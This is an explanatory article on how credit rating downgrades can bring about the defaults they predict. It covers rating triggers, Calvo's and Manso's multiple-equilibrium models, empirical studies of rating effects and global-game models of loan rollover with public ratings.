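# Credit rating agencies and self-fulfilling downgrades and defaults

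## How a credit rating can bring about the default it predicts

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Agencies rate companies, banks, governments and individual bonds, and lenders use the ratings to decide whom to lend to and what interest to charge. A downgrade (a cut in the rating) can therefore make default more likely by raising the borrower's interest bill or closing off its credit. In the extreme case, the downgrade causes a default that would not otherwise have happened, and the rating then counts as accurate. Critics accused the agencies of something close to this after the East Asian crisis of 1997–98 and again during the eurozone debt crisis of 2010–12.

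### Ratings and the firms that issue them

Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the credit rating business. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), had ten agencies on its register at the end of 2024. At the end of 2023, the big three accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings from registered agencies, and S&P alone accounted for 50%.

The borrower usually pays the agency for its rating. Under this issuer-pay model, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), the agency may see information that is not public and can publish the rating free of charge. Some agencies charge investors for access instead. An agency that takes money from the firms it rates has an obvious conflict of interest, but Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, argue that charging investors has drawbacks too, because it is hard to stop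 non-payers from benefiting and the seller gains by keeping its information out of market prices. Issuer-pay matters for feedback mainly because the rating is made public, so every lender sees it at once.

The agencies give their opinions as letter grades. Fitch uses the same letters as S&P. The brokerage firm Schwab matches S&P's scale to Moody's roughly as follows.

| S&P | Moody's | Meaning, in S&P's definitions |
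|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong capacity to pay |
| AA | Aa | Very strong capacity |
| A | A | Strong, but somewhat exposed to bad economic conditions |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate, and more exposed to bad conditions |
| BB | Ba | Faces major uncertainties, though not an immediate threat |
| B | B | Able to pay now, but more vulnerable |
| CCC | Caa | Dependent on favourable conditions |
| CC, C | Ca | Highly vulnerable; default expected or close |
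| D | C | In default |

S&P adds a plus or minus to grades from AA to CCC, and Moody's adds a 1, 2 or 3, so that A+ corresponds to A1. Each step is called a notch. The most important division on the scale is between investment grade, which is BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) and above, and speculative grade, or "junk", which is everything below.

S&P describes its grades as a ranking of borrowers, not as exact default probabilities. The ranking has a good record. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate of companies rated AAA at 0.34% over 1981–2024. *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (S&P Global Ratings, 2025) reports that all but one of the companies that were rated at the start of 2024 and defaulted that year were speculative grade. These figures cannot show whether ratings cause defaults, because a company that failed due to its low rating still counts as a success for the agency.

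Feedback matters most for a borrower that must soon borrow again. Companies and governments usually repay a bond by selling a new one, a practice known as rollover. A borrower that relies on this can fail despite ample future income if nobody will lend to it when the old debt comes due. The SEC's report gives an example from American commercial property, where many loans made in 2013 and 2014 left a large final payment due at maturity. Those borrowers have to repay in full or refinance at higher interest rates, and some may need to put in their own money.

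### Four channels from a downgrade to higher default risk

Sangiorgi and Spatt write that ratings "not only reflect, but also affect, fundamental values". The effect can occur through lenders' beliefs, rules on what investors may hold, the borrower's own contracts, and central banks.

A lender who trusts an agency's judgement will treat a downgrade as news and ask for more interest. This effect is hard to demonstrate because downgrades tend to coincide with real bad news about the borrower. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a natural experiment that avoids this problem. In April 1982 Moody's first added numbers to its letter ratings, so that a firm rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Nothing had happened to the firms, but the economists Kliger and Sarig found that bond yields moved in the direction the new numbers implied. This is good evidence that ratings affect the cost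 of borrowing, though it does not show that any firm defaulted as a result.

Investment mandates and regulation can drive away buyers even when their opinion of the borrower has not changed. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, or track an index that contains nothing else. In 2005 Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices treated bonds on which the agencies disagreed, which moved some of them from junk to investment grade. Manso reports that these bonds then earned unusually high returns, although the change was purely mechanical. Regulations also rely on ratings. US insurers commonly use them to calculate how much capital they must hold against an investment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from most of their regulations, but Sangiorgi and Spatt note that it does not bind the states, which regulate insurance.

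Some borrowers sign contracts under which a downgrade makes default more likely. These contracts contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate, require collateral or bring repayment forward when a rating falls. If a company owes $1 billion at 6% and a downgrade to junk raises the rate to 8%, it must pay another $20 million a year when it can least afford to. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported having rating triggers. The survey followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose contracts included such triggers. Manso also cites a study by Kraft which found that agencies were reluctant to downgrade borrowers with triggers, so the agencies seem to take the danger seriously.

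The remaining channel is central bank lending. Central banks lend to commercial banks against collateral, and may accept a bond only if its rating meets a minimum. From late 2008 the European Central Bank's ordinary minimum was BBB-. If a government's rating fell below that, commercial banks could no longer borrow against its bonds unless the central bank made an exception, so they had less reason to buy the next issue.

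### A loan with three self-confirming forecasts

A small example shows how far the feedback can go. A borrower owes 100 today and must borrow the whole sum afresh. It will repay out of next year's revenue, which is equally likely to take any value between 95 and 260. If revenue falls short of the amount due, the borrower defaults and the lenders recover nothing. The lenders are content to break even, the interest rate on a safe loan is zero, and they take the probability of default, *p*, from a rater's announcement. To get 100 back on average, they must charge an amount *F* such that *F* × (1 − *p*) = 100, or

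*F* = 100 / (1 − *p*).

The borrower defaults whenever revenue is less than *F*. Possible revenues span a range of 165, so the true probability of default is

(*F* − 95) / 165.

The announcement is self-confirming if this true probability equals the announced *p*. Substituting the first formula into the second and simplifying gives 33*p*² − 14*p* + 1 = 0, whose solutions are 1/11 and 1/3.

If the rater announces 9.1%, the lenders charge 110, and the borrower defaults if revenue falls between 95 and 110, which happens 9.1% of the time. If the rater announces 33.3%, the lenders charge 150, and revenue falls short of 150 exactly a third of the time. Announcing that default is certain would also be accurate, though the equation does not cover this case because it involves no loan. No charge can compensate lenders for certain default, so nobody lends, and the borrower cannot pay the 100 it owes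 today. A rater judged only on accuracy would get a perfect score for any of the three announcements. The borrower is the same in all three cases, with an average revenue of 177.5 against a debt of 100.

Other announcements are wrong, and what happens next depends on whether they are above or below 33.3%. Suppose that before anyone signs the loan, the rater corrects its forecast to the true probability, the lenders reprice, and the two repeat this several times. The table shows this process starting from announcements of 30% and 36%.

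| Round | Charge, starting from 30% | Resulting default probability | Charge, starting from 36% | Resulting default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142.9 | 29.0% | 156.3 | 37.1% |
| 2 | 140.9 | 27.8% | 159.0 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 138.5 | 26.4% | 163.4 | 41.5% |
| 4 | 135.8 | 24.7% | 170.9 | 46.0% |
| 5 | 132.8 | 22.9% | 185.1 | 54.6% |
| 6 | 129.8 | 21.1% | 220.2 | 75.9% |
| 7 | 126.7 | 19.2% | 415.1 | lending stops |

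The forecast that began at 30% keeps falling towards 9.1%. The one that began at 36% rises slowly at first, then quickly, until in the seventh round the lenders would need 415 from a borrower whose revenue cannot exceed 260. The tipping point is a forecast of 33.3%. Near it, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true default probability by about 1.36 points, so errors grow, whereas near 9.1% the same increase adds only about 0.73 points, so errors shrink. Each opening forecast was only about one point away from the default probability it produced, so a rater checking its forecasts against outcomes would have trouble noticing a problem.

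### Calvo's argument and what it requires

The idea comes from *Servicing the Public Debt* (Calvo, 1988), which concerns governments and contains no rating agency. *Crises and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos, 2013) sets out the steps. A government borrows a fixed amount and later decides what fraction to repudiate. Repudiation has a cost, but it lets the government avoid taxes that damage the economy. A higher interest rate increases the amount the government owes, and so its temptation to repudiate. Lenders foresee this and demand a rate that makes up for the fraction they expect to lose. At intermediate costs of repudiation, the government repays if lenders expect full repayment and charge a low rate, but repudiates if they expect repudiation and charge a high one. Both outcomes are consistent with everyone behaving sensibly, a situation economists call multiple equilibria. *International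 Economics* (Feenstra and Taylor, 2011) gives a textbook version with uniformly distributed income, much like the loan above. A rating is one thing that could lead lenders to hold one expectation rather than the other.

The argument requires many small lenders. A single bank making the whole loan could work out that 110 breaks even as well as 150, and offer 110. But if the other lenders are charging 150 per 100 lent, a lender who offers its own small share at 110 still faces a one-in-three chance of default, and loses money on average because it is repaid less when the borrower doesn't default.

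The terms of the borrowing also matter. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* (Ayres, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the usual model, where the borrower moves first, several equilibria arise only if the borrower fixes the sum it raises today. If it instead fixed the sum it would repay, say 110, its default probability would be set at 9.1%, and well-informed lenders would pay 100 for the promise. Lenders who relied on a rater's announced default probability of 33.3% would pay only 73. To raise the missing 27, the borrower would have to promise a larger repayment, which would restart the spiral.

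Ayres and colleagues also point to a weakness in examples like this one, where revenues are spread smoothly. At the high-interest solution, a borrower that needed slightly more money would owe less. Raising 102 would mean owing 138, while raising 100 would mean owing 150. It is hard to believe that a market would settle there. The problem disappears if good and bad years are distinct. Suppose revenue is 110 with a probability of one in five, and 260 otherwise. Lenders who ask for 100 back are certain to get it. Lenders who ask for 125 cause a default in the bad year and lose everything, but on average they also break even. Both outcomes remain possible if the forecast is slightly wrong. They are both possible only for loans between 88 and 110, since a smaller loan is safe even at the higher rate and a larger one defaults in the bad year whatever the rate.

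A related line of work studies the case where lenders expect certain default and refuse to lend at all. Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis*, describe a range of debt in which a government prefers to repay if it can sell new bonds and prefers to default if it cannot. Cole and Kehoe (1998; final version 2000), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, call this range the crisis zone and show that longer-dated debt can shrink it. High interest costs and a refusal to lend can also operate in sequence. In the model of *Multiplicity in Sovereign Default Models*, pessimism first raises the borrower's interest costs, and its debt then grows into the zone where a refusal to lend causes default.

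### Reporting, worsening and selecting

Someone who blames a downgrade for a default might mean that the downgrade reported bad news, that it worsened a bad position, or that it brought about a default that need not have happened. People often confuse these claims, so the later sections examine which of them fits each historical case.

In the loan example, suppose every possible revenue falls by 1, so that the range runs from 94 to 259. At the old charge of 110, the default probability rises from 9.1% to 9.7%. A rater who publishes that change is reporting. But lenders now raise their charge, which makes default more likely and leads them to raise it again, until the charge settles at 113 and the default probability at 11.6%. About three-quarters of the total increase comes from this repricing. If lenders learned of the trouble from the rater, the downgrade has worsened the borrower's position,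 although the borrower will still probably repay. A downgrade can also select the outcome. The fall in revenue has lowered the tipping point from 33.3% to 31.5%, and if a downgrade leads lenders to expect a default probability above that, they make no loan, even though a forecast of 11.6% would have proved just as accurate.

Suppose instead that every possible revenue falls by 5. The most that lenders can then expect to recover, whatever interest rate they charge, is 98.5. Nobody will lend 100, so default is the only forecast that can come true, and a rater who predicts it has not determined the outcome. But an outside observer would see bad news, a steep downgrade and then no more credit, exactly as in the previous case.

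This makes the historical evidence hard to interpret. A sudden jump in interest rates does not prove that pessimism was the cause, since in the model of Ayres and colleagues rates also jump when debt passes the level above which they would be high whatever lenders believed. A steady relationship between interest rates and debt does not rule out pessimism either. Lagi and Bar-Yam (2018), in *The European debt crisis*, found that yearly averages of Greek interest rates from 2001 to 2011 closely followed the ratio of debt to national income, though they allowed for departures over shorter periods. Even the yearly pattern is compatible with lenders making the debt worse, because the interest they charge adds to it.

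Between 1993 and 1999, Argentina paid on average seven percentage points more interest than the United States on its dollar bonds, although its public debt was only 35% of national income. Ayres and colleagues calculate that the extra interest added up to about 15% of national income, nearly half of Argentina's 1993 debt, and ask whether the country would have defaulted in 2002 if it had borrowed at lower interest rates. In their model, Argentina defaults repeatedly when lenders are pessimistic but almost never when they are optimistic. However, they assumed the pessimism rather than measuring it. They also found that lenders' beliefs could set off a crisis only during a long stagnation, when the borrower was already weak.

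## A model in which several different ratings would all prove accurate

In the models of Calvo and of Ayres and colleagues, lenders are optimistic or pessimistic, and no agency issues ratings. Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* adds a rater whose only aim is accuracy. The rater grades a firm continuously, while the firm's shareholders decide when to stop paying its debts. Several rating policies can then be accurate for the same firm, even though they lead to very different chances of default. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013 with the same abstract as its August 2011 draft, so the main claims did not change.

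### How the rater and the shareholders respond to each other

The firm's cash flow rises and falls at random. The firm pays more interest on its existing debt when its rating is lower, as under a rating trigger. A firm that keeps rolling over short-term debt is in much the same position even without such a clause, because the interest rate on each new loan depends on the firm's rating at the time.

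Shareholders receive the cash flow that remains after interest. When there is a shortfall, they must cover it with their own money, and they do so for as long as they expect a recovery to repay them. If cash flow falls below a certain level, the default boundary, they stop paying and the firm defaults. Manso's formulas give this boundary for a firm whose cash flow grows by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 25%, when the discount rate is 6%. If the firm owes a fixed 1 a year after tax, shareholders keep paying until cash flow has fallen to 0.37. If it owes 1.5, they stop at 0.55.

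The rater can see the cash flow too. Each rating stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period. Suppose there are only two ratings, high and low, and the dividing line is a 20% chance of default. The rater works out the rating threshold, which is the level of cash flow at which the firm's chance of default is exactly 20%. It gives the firm the high rating if its cash flow is above the threshold and the low rating if it is below.

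Write *b* for the default boundary and *H* for the rating threshold. Shareholders choose the boundary that is best for them given the threshold, *b* = *B*(*H*), and the rater chooses the threshold that is accurate given the boundary, *H* = *R*(*b*). In equilibrium both hold at once, so

*b* = *B*(*R*(*b*)).

A boundary that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, and the ratings that go with it are self-confirming.

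Both functions slope upwards. If the rater raises the threshold, the firm spends more of its life paying the higher rate. Staying in business then costs shareholders more, so they give up sooner. If shareholders give up sooner, the firm is closer to default at any given cash flow, and an accurate rater must demand more cash flow for the same rating. When responses reinforce each other like this, a theorem of Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is at least one equilibrium, and that there is a lowest and a highest. Manso calls the lowest the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the highest the tough-rating-agency equilibrium.

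Manso also gives a procedure for finding the equilibria. It starts with the softest possible policy, which gives the high rating however little the firm earns. Shareholders respond with the lowest boundary they would ever choose. The rater computes the accurate threshold for that boundary, shareholders respond to the new threshold, and so on. The boundary can only rise, but it can't pass an equilibrium, because the upward slopes ensure that a boundary below an equilibrium at one step is no higher than that equilibrium at the next. It therefore settles at the soft equilibrium. If the procedure starts instead with the toughest policy, which gives the low rating at every level of cash flow, the boundary falls until it reaches the tough equilibrium. If both runs end at the same boundary, the firm has only one equilibrium.

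The procedure also works on the loan example. A rater who starts by forecasting a 0% chance of default and keeps correcting the forecast moves to 3.0%, 4.9%, 6.2%, 7.0% and eventually 9.1%. A rater who starts by forecasting certain default stays there, because nobody lends. Neither starting point leads to the other accurate forecast, 33.3%.

### An example with three equilibria

In Manso's numerical example, cash flow tends to return to a long-run average of 1. The speed of reversion is 0.15, so half of any gap closes in four to five years on average. Volatility is 0.4 and the discount rate is 6%. The firm pays 0.75 a year with the high rating and 1.3 with the low one, and a 20% chance of default separates the two ratings.

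This firm has three equilibria. If bankruptcy destroys 20% of its value, the present value of the expected bankruptcy cost is close to zero in the soft equilibrium and 10% of the firm's asset value in the tough one. The firm would lose the full 20% if it defaulted immediately, so it survives for a while even in the tough equilibrium.

The rating matters so much here because it determines the firm's interest payments. An average cash flow of 1 a year, discounted at 6%, is worth 16.7. The interest payments are worth 12.5 if the firm keeps the high rating for ever and 21.7 if it keeps the low one. Shareholders of a highly rated firm have good reason to wait out a bad year, since they would profit if cash flow returned to average. With the low rating, an average cash flow would not cover the interest unless the firm also regained the high rating.

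### When only one rating policy is accurate

If the interest payment is the same whatever the rating, shareholders have no reason to respond to the rating, and the boundary doesn't move. The rating then has no effect on the risk of default, so only one rating can be accurate.

The equilibrium is also unique if cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a common assumption in finance under which a given percentage change is equally likely at every level of cash flow. The chance of default then depends only on the ratio of cash flow to the boundary, so an accurate rater sets each threshold at a fixed multiple of the boundary. If a second equilibrium had a boundary twice as high, its thresholds would be twice as high too. Shareholders at the higher boundary would face the same interest payments and the same chances of an upgrade as those at the lower one, but would have twice the cash flow.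 Since giving up is only just worthwhile at the lower boundary, it would not be worthwhile at the higher one, so the second equilibrium cannot exist.

The argument fails when cash flow tends to return to an average, because shareholders cannot count on a high cash flow to last. Manso cites several studies which found that company earnings behave this way. The case with several equilibria could therefore matter for real firms, although Manso doesn't show how often it would arise among them. A rater whose software assumed geometric Brownian motion would always find a single accurate rating policy, even for a firm that had three.

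### The credit cliff and stress tests

Manso proves that if there is only one equilibrium, it is stable, meaning that repeated responses lead to it from any starting point. Slightly bad news then leads to a slightly lower rating. With several equilibria, a firm may instead face a credit cliff, where a small deterioration sets off a run of downgrades or an immediate default.

This can happen if the soft equilibrium is itself unstable. When the rater becomes a little tougher, shareholders default a little sooner, so the rater must become tougher still to remain accurate, and the process continues until it reaches the tough equilibrium. Manso calls this a "death spiral" if the tough equilibrium involves immediate default. As Manso acknowledges, such instability requires a coincidence, because the graphs of the rater's and shareholders' responses must touch at the soft equilibrium without crossing.

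The other version does not depend on such a coincidence. The soft equilibrium is stable, but a small unexpected shock, such as a rise in the discount rate, removes it and leaves only the tough one. The same happens in the loan example if every possible revenue falls by the same amount.

| Fall in revenue | Lowest accurate forecast of default | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 31.5% |
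| 2 | 14.6% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| 3.1 | 100% | none |

The first 3 units of lost revenue raise the forecast by about 11 percentage points. The next tenth of a unit, which is less than 0.1% of average revenue, raises it by 80 points. An agency that moved from the fourth row to the fifth overnight would look negligent, even though both of its forecasts were accurate when it made them. Critics therefore cannot infer negligence from a sudden collapse in a rating. But an agency that also calculated the tipping point would have had some warning, since the gap between the forecast and the tipping point shrinks from 24 points to 4 before the jump.

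After Enron's collapse, Moody's began to use stress tests to check whether a firm could survive if downgrades set off its rating triggers. In Manso's terms, such a test shows what would happen under the tough policy. A firm that fails the test would not survive the tough equilibrium, but there may also be a soft equilibrium in which it keeps its rating and survives, so that the rating proves accurate. The borrower in the first row of the table would fail the test because a forecast of certain default would ruin it, yet 9.1% is also an accurate forecast. To justify a downgrade on grounds of accuracy, the rater would also have to start from the soft end and find that the firm still ended up with a lower rating.

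This argument seems right, but it assumes that the firm will stay in the soft equilibrium. Manso acknowledges elsewhere that public pressure on agencies, or an irrelevant event, might determine which equilibrium occurs. If the borrower in the first row had a 5% chance of being pushed into certain default, its true default probability would be about 13.6%, and higher once lenders had repriced the loan. A modest downgrade would then be accurate.

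### Two raters and one contract

Manso next supposes that two agencies rate the same firm, and that each wants to be more accurate than the other. In equilibrium they must use the same thresholds, since otherwise at least one of them would be wrong and could do better. The equilibrium that survives depends on what the debt contract specifies for cases where the two ratings differ.

Suppose the contract uses the lower rating, and both agencies follow the soft policy. If one switches to the tough policy, its ratings determine the interest rate. The firm then pays more interest and its shareholders default sooner, which makes the tough agency accurate and its rival too generous, so the rival has to switch too. Once both are tough, neither can gain by softening, because the higher rating doesn't affect the interest rate, and only the tough equilibrium remains. If the contract uses the higher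 rating, the reverse argument leaves only the soft equilibrium.

Lenders deciding whether to roll over a loan may give weight to both ratings. Manso has a partial result for this case. If one agency can force the firm into immediate default by adopting the tough policy, even if the other agency does not, the tough equilibrium is again the only one.

Manso reports that Wiemann checked 50 randomly chosen loan contracts with rating triggers from 1993 to 2008 and found that 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. On this evidence, competition would push about as many of these firms towards the soft equilibrium as towards the tough one, so Manso's warning that competition can increase defaults applies only to some borrowers. The result also depends on agencies considering only the firm's current cash flow. Manso notes that agencies could sustain any of the equilibria if they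 were patient enough and could respond to each other's past behaviour.

This model leaves out rating shopping, another effect of competition. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes how a firm approaches several agencies and hires the one that offers the best rating. This pushes ratings up. In Manso's model, agencies care only about accuracy and have no customers to win.

### What the model takes for granted

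Manso treats the firm's cash flow as given, so bankruptcy costs are the only loss that a rating policy can cause. The soft equilibrium is therefore always best, and Manso sees merit in a small fee that the firm pays the agency for as long as it survives. Manso concedes that the tough equilibrium might sometimes be better if shareholders could also choose the firm's investments. Fear of a harsh rating might, for example, keep them from gambling with the lenders' money. This weakens the case for soft ratings, but it doesn't affect the finding that several rating policies can be accurate.

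The model also assumes that the firm has debt priced on its rating. But firms choose whether to take on such debt, and *Credit Rating Inflation* points out that those that do may have good private information about their prospects, or may be too optimistic. Firms with good private information will probably suffer fewer downgrades than other firms, so a researcher who simply compared firms with and without rating triggers could underestimate the risk of the triggers.

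### Evidence that ratings change borrowing costs and investment

The model assumes that a rating affects what a firm pays to borrow, beyond the effect of any bad news that caused the rating. Economists test this assumption with natural experiments.

Moody's refinement of its scale in April 1982 is the best-known case. Moody's applied it to all bonds at once, without announcing it in advance. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, found a statistically significant change in the yields of bonds that the new scale in effect downgraded. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, looked at shares as well as bonds. When a rating was better than expected, the firm's debt gained value and its shares lost value, and when it was worse the opposite happened. The total value of the firm did not change.

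Manso cites Kliger and Sarig in support of the model's premise, but the result for shares fits the model poorly. If a better rating mainly made borrowing cheaper, shareholders should gain. If investors instead learned that the firm was less risky than they had thought, value should move from shareholders to bondholders, as it did in the study, because shareholders gain most from large swings in the firm's value and bondholders bear much of the loss. The study is good evidence that investors take notice of ratings, but much weaker evidence of feedback.

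The 1982 episode is also hard to interpret because a bond that moved closer to junk became less attractive to investors whose rules might later force them to sell it, even if no one had learned anything new. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) avoids this problem by studying 1909, when John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds and no regulation or mandate referred to them. Yields rose by 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on bonds whose grade was worse than their price had implied. Moody's grades could largely be reproduced from published accounts, so investors seem to have responded to a simple letter even when it contained little new information. Manso argues that removing ratings from regulation will not end the feedback as long as investors find ratings informative, and the 1909 evidence supports that view.

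Rules and mandates tied to ratings have their own effects on bond yields. In February 2003 the SEC certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, so its ratings began to count under bond investment regulations. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that yields then moved in the direction of Dominion's ratings. A Dominion rating one notch higher was associated with a cost of debt 39 basis points lower, mainly where Dominion's rating was better than the other agencies'. Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014), in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, studied bonds that moved up to investment grade under the 2005 change in the Lehman Brothers bond indices. Their yields fell by an abnormal 21 basis points, although their regulatory treatment stayed the same.

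The most ambitious test examines what companies do after a downgrade. Agencies have rarely rated a company above its own government, a practice known as the sovereign ceiling. When a government is downgraded, companies rated at or above its level are likely to be downgraded too, while slightly weaker companies below the ceiling often keep their ratings. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) compared 73 companies at the ceiling with similar ones below it, using downgrades of governments between 1990 and 2013. In the year of the downgrade, investment by the companies at the ceiling fell from 26.6% to 17.7% of capital, while investment by the comparison companies fell by only 2.6 percentage points. If general economic trouble were the cause, one would expect the weaker companies to cut investment at least as much.

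*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Gillum 2017), a digest of the article of the same title, reports that bond yields for companies at the ceiling rose by 34 basis points more than those of the comparison group within three months, and by 61 more within six. Net debt issuance by companies at the ceiling fell from 7.5% to 2.4% of assets, while the comparison group's fell by 2.3 percentage points, though Almeida and colleagues consider this result statistically weaker than the one for investment. Gillum adds that the two groups did not differ when a government was in fiscal trouble but kept its rating. This makes it harder to argue that companies at the ceiling are simply more exposed to their government's problems.

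Adelino and Ferreira (2014) applied the same design to banks and found that those at the ceiling cut lending and raised loan rates more than similar banks below it. The banks at the ceiling also did this for foreign borrowers, so weak loan demand at home cannot fully explain the result. A downgrade can therefore raise costs for borrowers whose own ratings have not changed.

Mora and Aintablian (2006), in *A Fabricated Ceiling?*, reason that if removing the ceiling rule gave investors no new information, the rule may not have been important. Almeida and colleagues point out that most of the downgrades in their sample came during or after financial crises, when companies had few other sources of money, and a rating may matter far more then than in calm markets. According to *Sovereign Risk Ceilings* (2026), a government's rating still effectively limits the ratings of domestic borrowers in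 emerging and developing economies.

The evidence for the premise is therefore strong, but the effects are much smaller than in Manso's example, where the low rating raises the firm's interest bill by 73%. On a 6% loan, an increase of 39 basis points raises the bill by 6.5%, and one of 61 basis points raises it by about 10%. The estimates are averages, mostly for modest changes in ratings, and a firm with rating triggers in its contracts may face a far larger increase if it falls to junk. But most borrowers are probably far from having three equilibria most of the time. The fall in investment may matter more than the rise in yields. If the cancelled projects would have been profitable, the downgrade also reduces the firm's future cash flow, which the model holds fixed.

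Evidence that downgrades cause defaults is harder to find. *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating* looks for it in ratings by Fitch, Moody's and S&P from 1990 to 2011. One of its methods matches downgraded borrowers with similar borrowers that kept their ratings, and another tries to correct for how agencies choose whom to downgrade. The methods broadly agree, and the paper concludes that some downgrades make the borrower's position worse. However, agencies often see confidential information, so two borrowers that look alike to a researcher may look different to the agency that downgraded only one of them. A statistical correction for this has to rely on assumptions about what the agency knew.

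## Ratings as public signals to lenders deciding whether to renew a loan

In Manso's model, a rating affects a firm by changing the interest the firm pays. A rating can also matter because every lender knows that the others have seen it. After a downgrade, a lender who believes a country is sound may still refuse to renew a loan to it, fearing that the other lenders will refuse. Economists study this problem with a model called the rollover game, in which lenders choose whether to renew their loans at an interest rate fixed in advance.

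### The rollover game

A country owes many small lenders short-term debt that is now due. Each lender can take its money now or renew the loan in return for a larger payment later. The country's reserves, plus any other credit it can draw on, equal a share θ of the maturing debt. The country avoids default if θ is at least as large as the share of lenders who take their money now. Otherwise it defaults, and the lenders who renewed get nothing.

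If θ is 1 or more, the country can pay everyone and survives whatever the lenders do. If θ is below 0, it needs new money even if every lender renews, and it defaults. If θ is between 0 and 1, each lender's best choice depends on what the others do. With reserves of 0.5, a lender who stays does well if the others stay and loses everything if they leave. If all the lenders know that θ is 0.5, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both self-confirming outcomes.

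Lenders' caution is measured by λ, the probability of repayment at which a lender is indifferent between renewing the loan and withdrawing. A lender choosing between 1 now and a later payment that would be worth 1.25 to it needs an 80% chance of repayment, so λ is 0.8. If lenders need cash urgently, they value the later payment less and λ rises.

### How private information can leave a single outcome

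Now suppose that lenders cannot observe the country's reserves, θ. Each has a private estimate, which may be too high or too low by up to 0.1, and λ is 0.8. A lender whose estimate is below 0.06 will leave whatever the others do, because the chance that reserves are above zero is less than 80%. These departures guarantee default if reserves are below 0.133. Lenders can work this out, so those with estimates below 0.193 leave too, which raises the default point to 0.244. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 0.337 and eventually to 0.80.

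The same reasoning applies starting from lenders with high estimates. Those with estimates above 1.06 stay whatever the others do, so a country with reserves of 0.967 is sure to survive. Knowing this, lenders with slightly lower estimates stay too, and the level of reserves above which survival is certain falls to 0.939 and eventually to 0.80. Both lines of reasoning end at the same point, so each level of reserves has only one possible outcome, and the country survives if its reserves are at least 0.80. Models of this kind are called global games.

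The default point, θ\*, equals λ whatever the size of the errors in lenders' estimates. A lender whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff between staying and leaving cannot tell whether other lenders are more or less optimistic, so it treats every share of departures from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The country survives if the share leaving is no greater than θ\*, and the lender therefore gives survival a probability of θ\*. Because the lender is indifferent between staying and leaving when that probability is λ, the two must be equal.

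Even when only one outcome is possible, it can be a bad one. A country with reserves of 0.6 defaults here, although it would have repaid every lender if they had all renewed their loans.

### A precise rating can bring several outcomes back

Both chains of reasoning start with lenders whose estimates are extreme. A lender with a middling estimate has to consider that others may think the country is hopeless, or may worry that someone else thinks so. A precise public announcement can remove those doubts, in which case the reasoning no longer leads to a single outcome.

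Carlson and Hale (2005), in *Courage to Capital?*, work out when this happens. In their model, lenders start with a common estimate of θ, each lender then receives a private one, and a rating agency publishes its own. Define the precision of an estimate as one divided by the variance of its error, and write *a*, *b* and *c* for the precision of the common estimate, the private estimates and the rating. Without a rating, there is a single outcome if *b* is at least *a*²/2π. With a rating, *b* must be at least

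(*a* + *c*)² / 2π.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, *c* is 4 and λ is 0.8. The precision of private information, 1, is then above the 0.16 needed to guarantee a single outcome without a rating, but below the 3.98 needed with one. Suppose also that lenders initially expect reserves of 0.91 and the agency publishes the same number. According to Carlson and Hale's formulas, without the rating the country would survive if its reserves were at least 0.88. With the rating there are two stable outcomes. In one, lenders are so confident in each other that reserves of 0.01 are enough. In the other, the country needs 0.99. The rating matched what lenders already expected, but it made them more certain of that number and more certain that other lenders believed it too. If the published number had been much higher or lower, there would have been only one outcome.

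Ratings can cause trouble even when only one outcome is possible. Carlson and Hale show that lenders respond more strongly to a change in the country's expected reserves when there is a rating, because they put more weight on shared information. *Endogenous Credit Ratings* (Jorge 2012) adds a market price that both lenders and agencies watch. Borrowers near the default point face a credit cliff, where a little bad news leads many lenders to leave and even a small mistake in the agency's own information can cause a steep downgrade.

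Lenders can also lose trust in an agency for reasons unrelated to the country it rates. Carlson and Hale imagine a country that is in the better of two possible outcomes because lenders rely on its rating. The agency then fails to foresee a crisis elsewhere, and lenders pay less attention to its ratings. The country returns to having a single possible outcome, which is probably worse than the one it had before, even though the agency has not changed its rating.

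None of this shows that countries would be better off without agencies. Carlson and Hale leave out the cost of gathering information, and some lenders might never lend abroad if they had to do all the research themselves.

### A rater that knows its call affects the outcome

In Carlson and Hale's model, the agency simply publishes what it has learned. Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2018), in *Credit Rating and Debt Crises*, ask what happens if the agency chooses its ratings to protect its record. In a 2016 draft, *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises*, the agency rates a country either good or bad. It receives a payoff of 1 if a good rating precedes repayment or a bad rating precedes default, and 0 otherwise. The agency anticipates that lenders will react to its rating, and lenders know that it does.

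Agencies seem to think about their own influence. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, quote a document in which Moody's acknowledges that it considers how a rating action might affect the borrower's access to markets.

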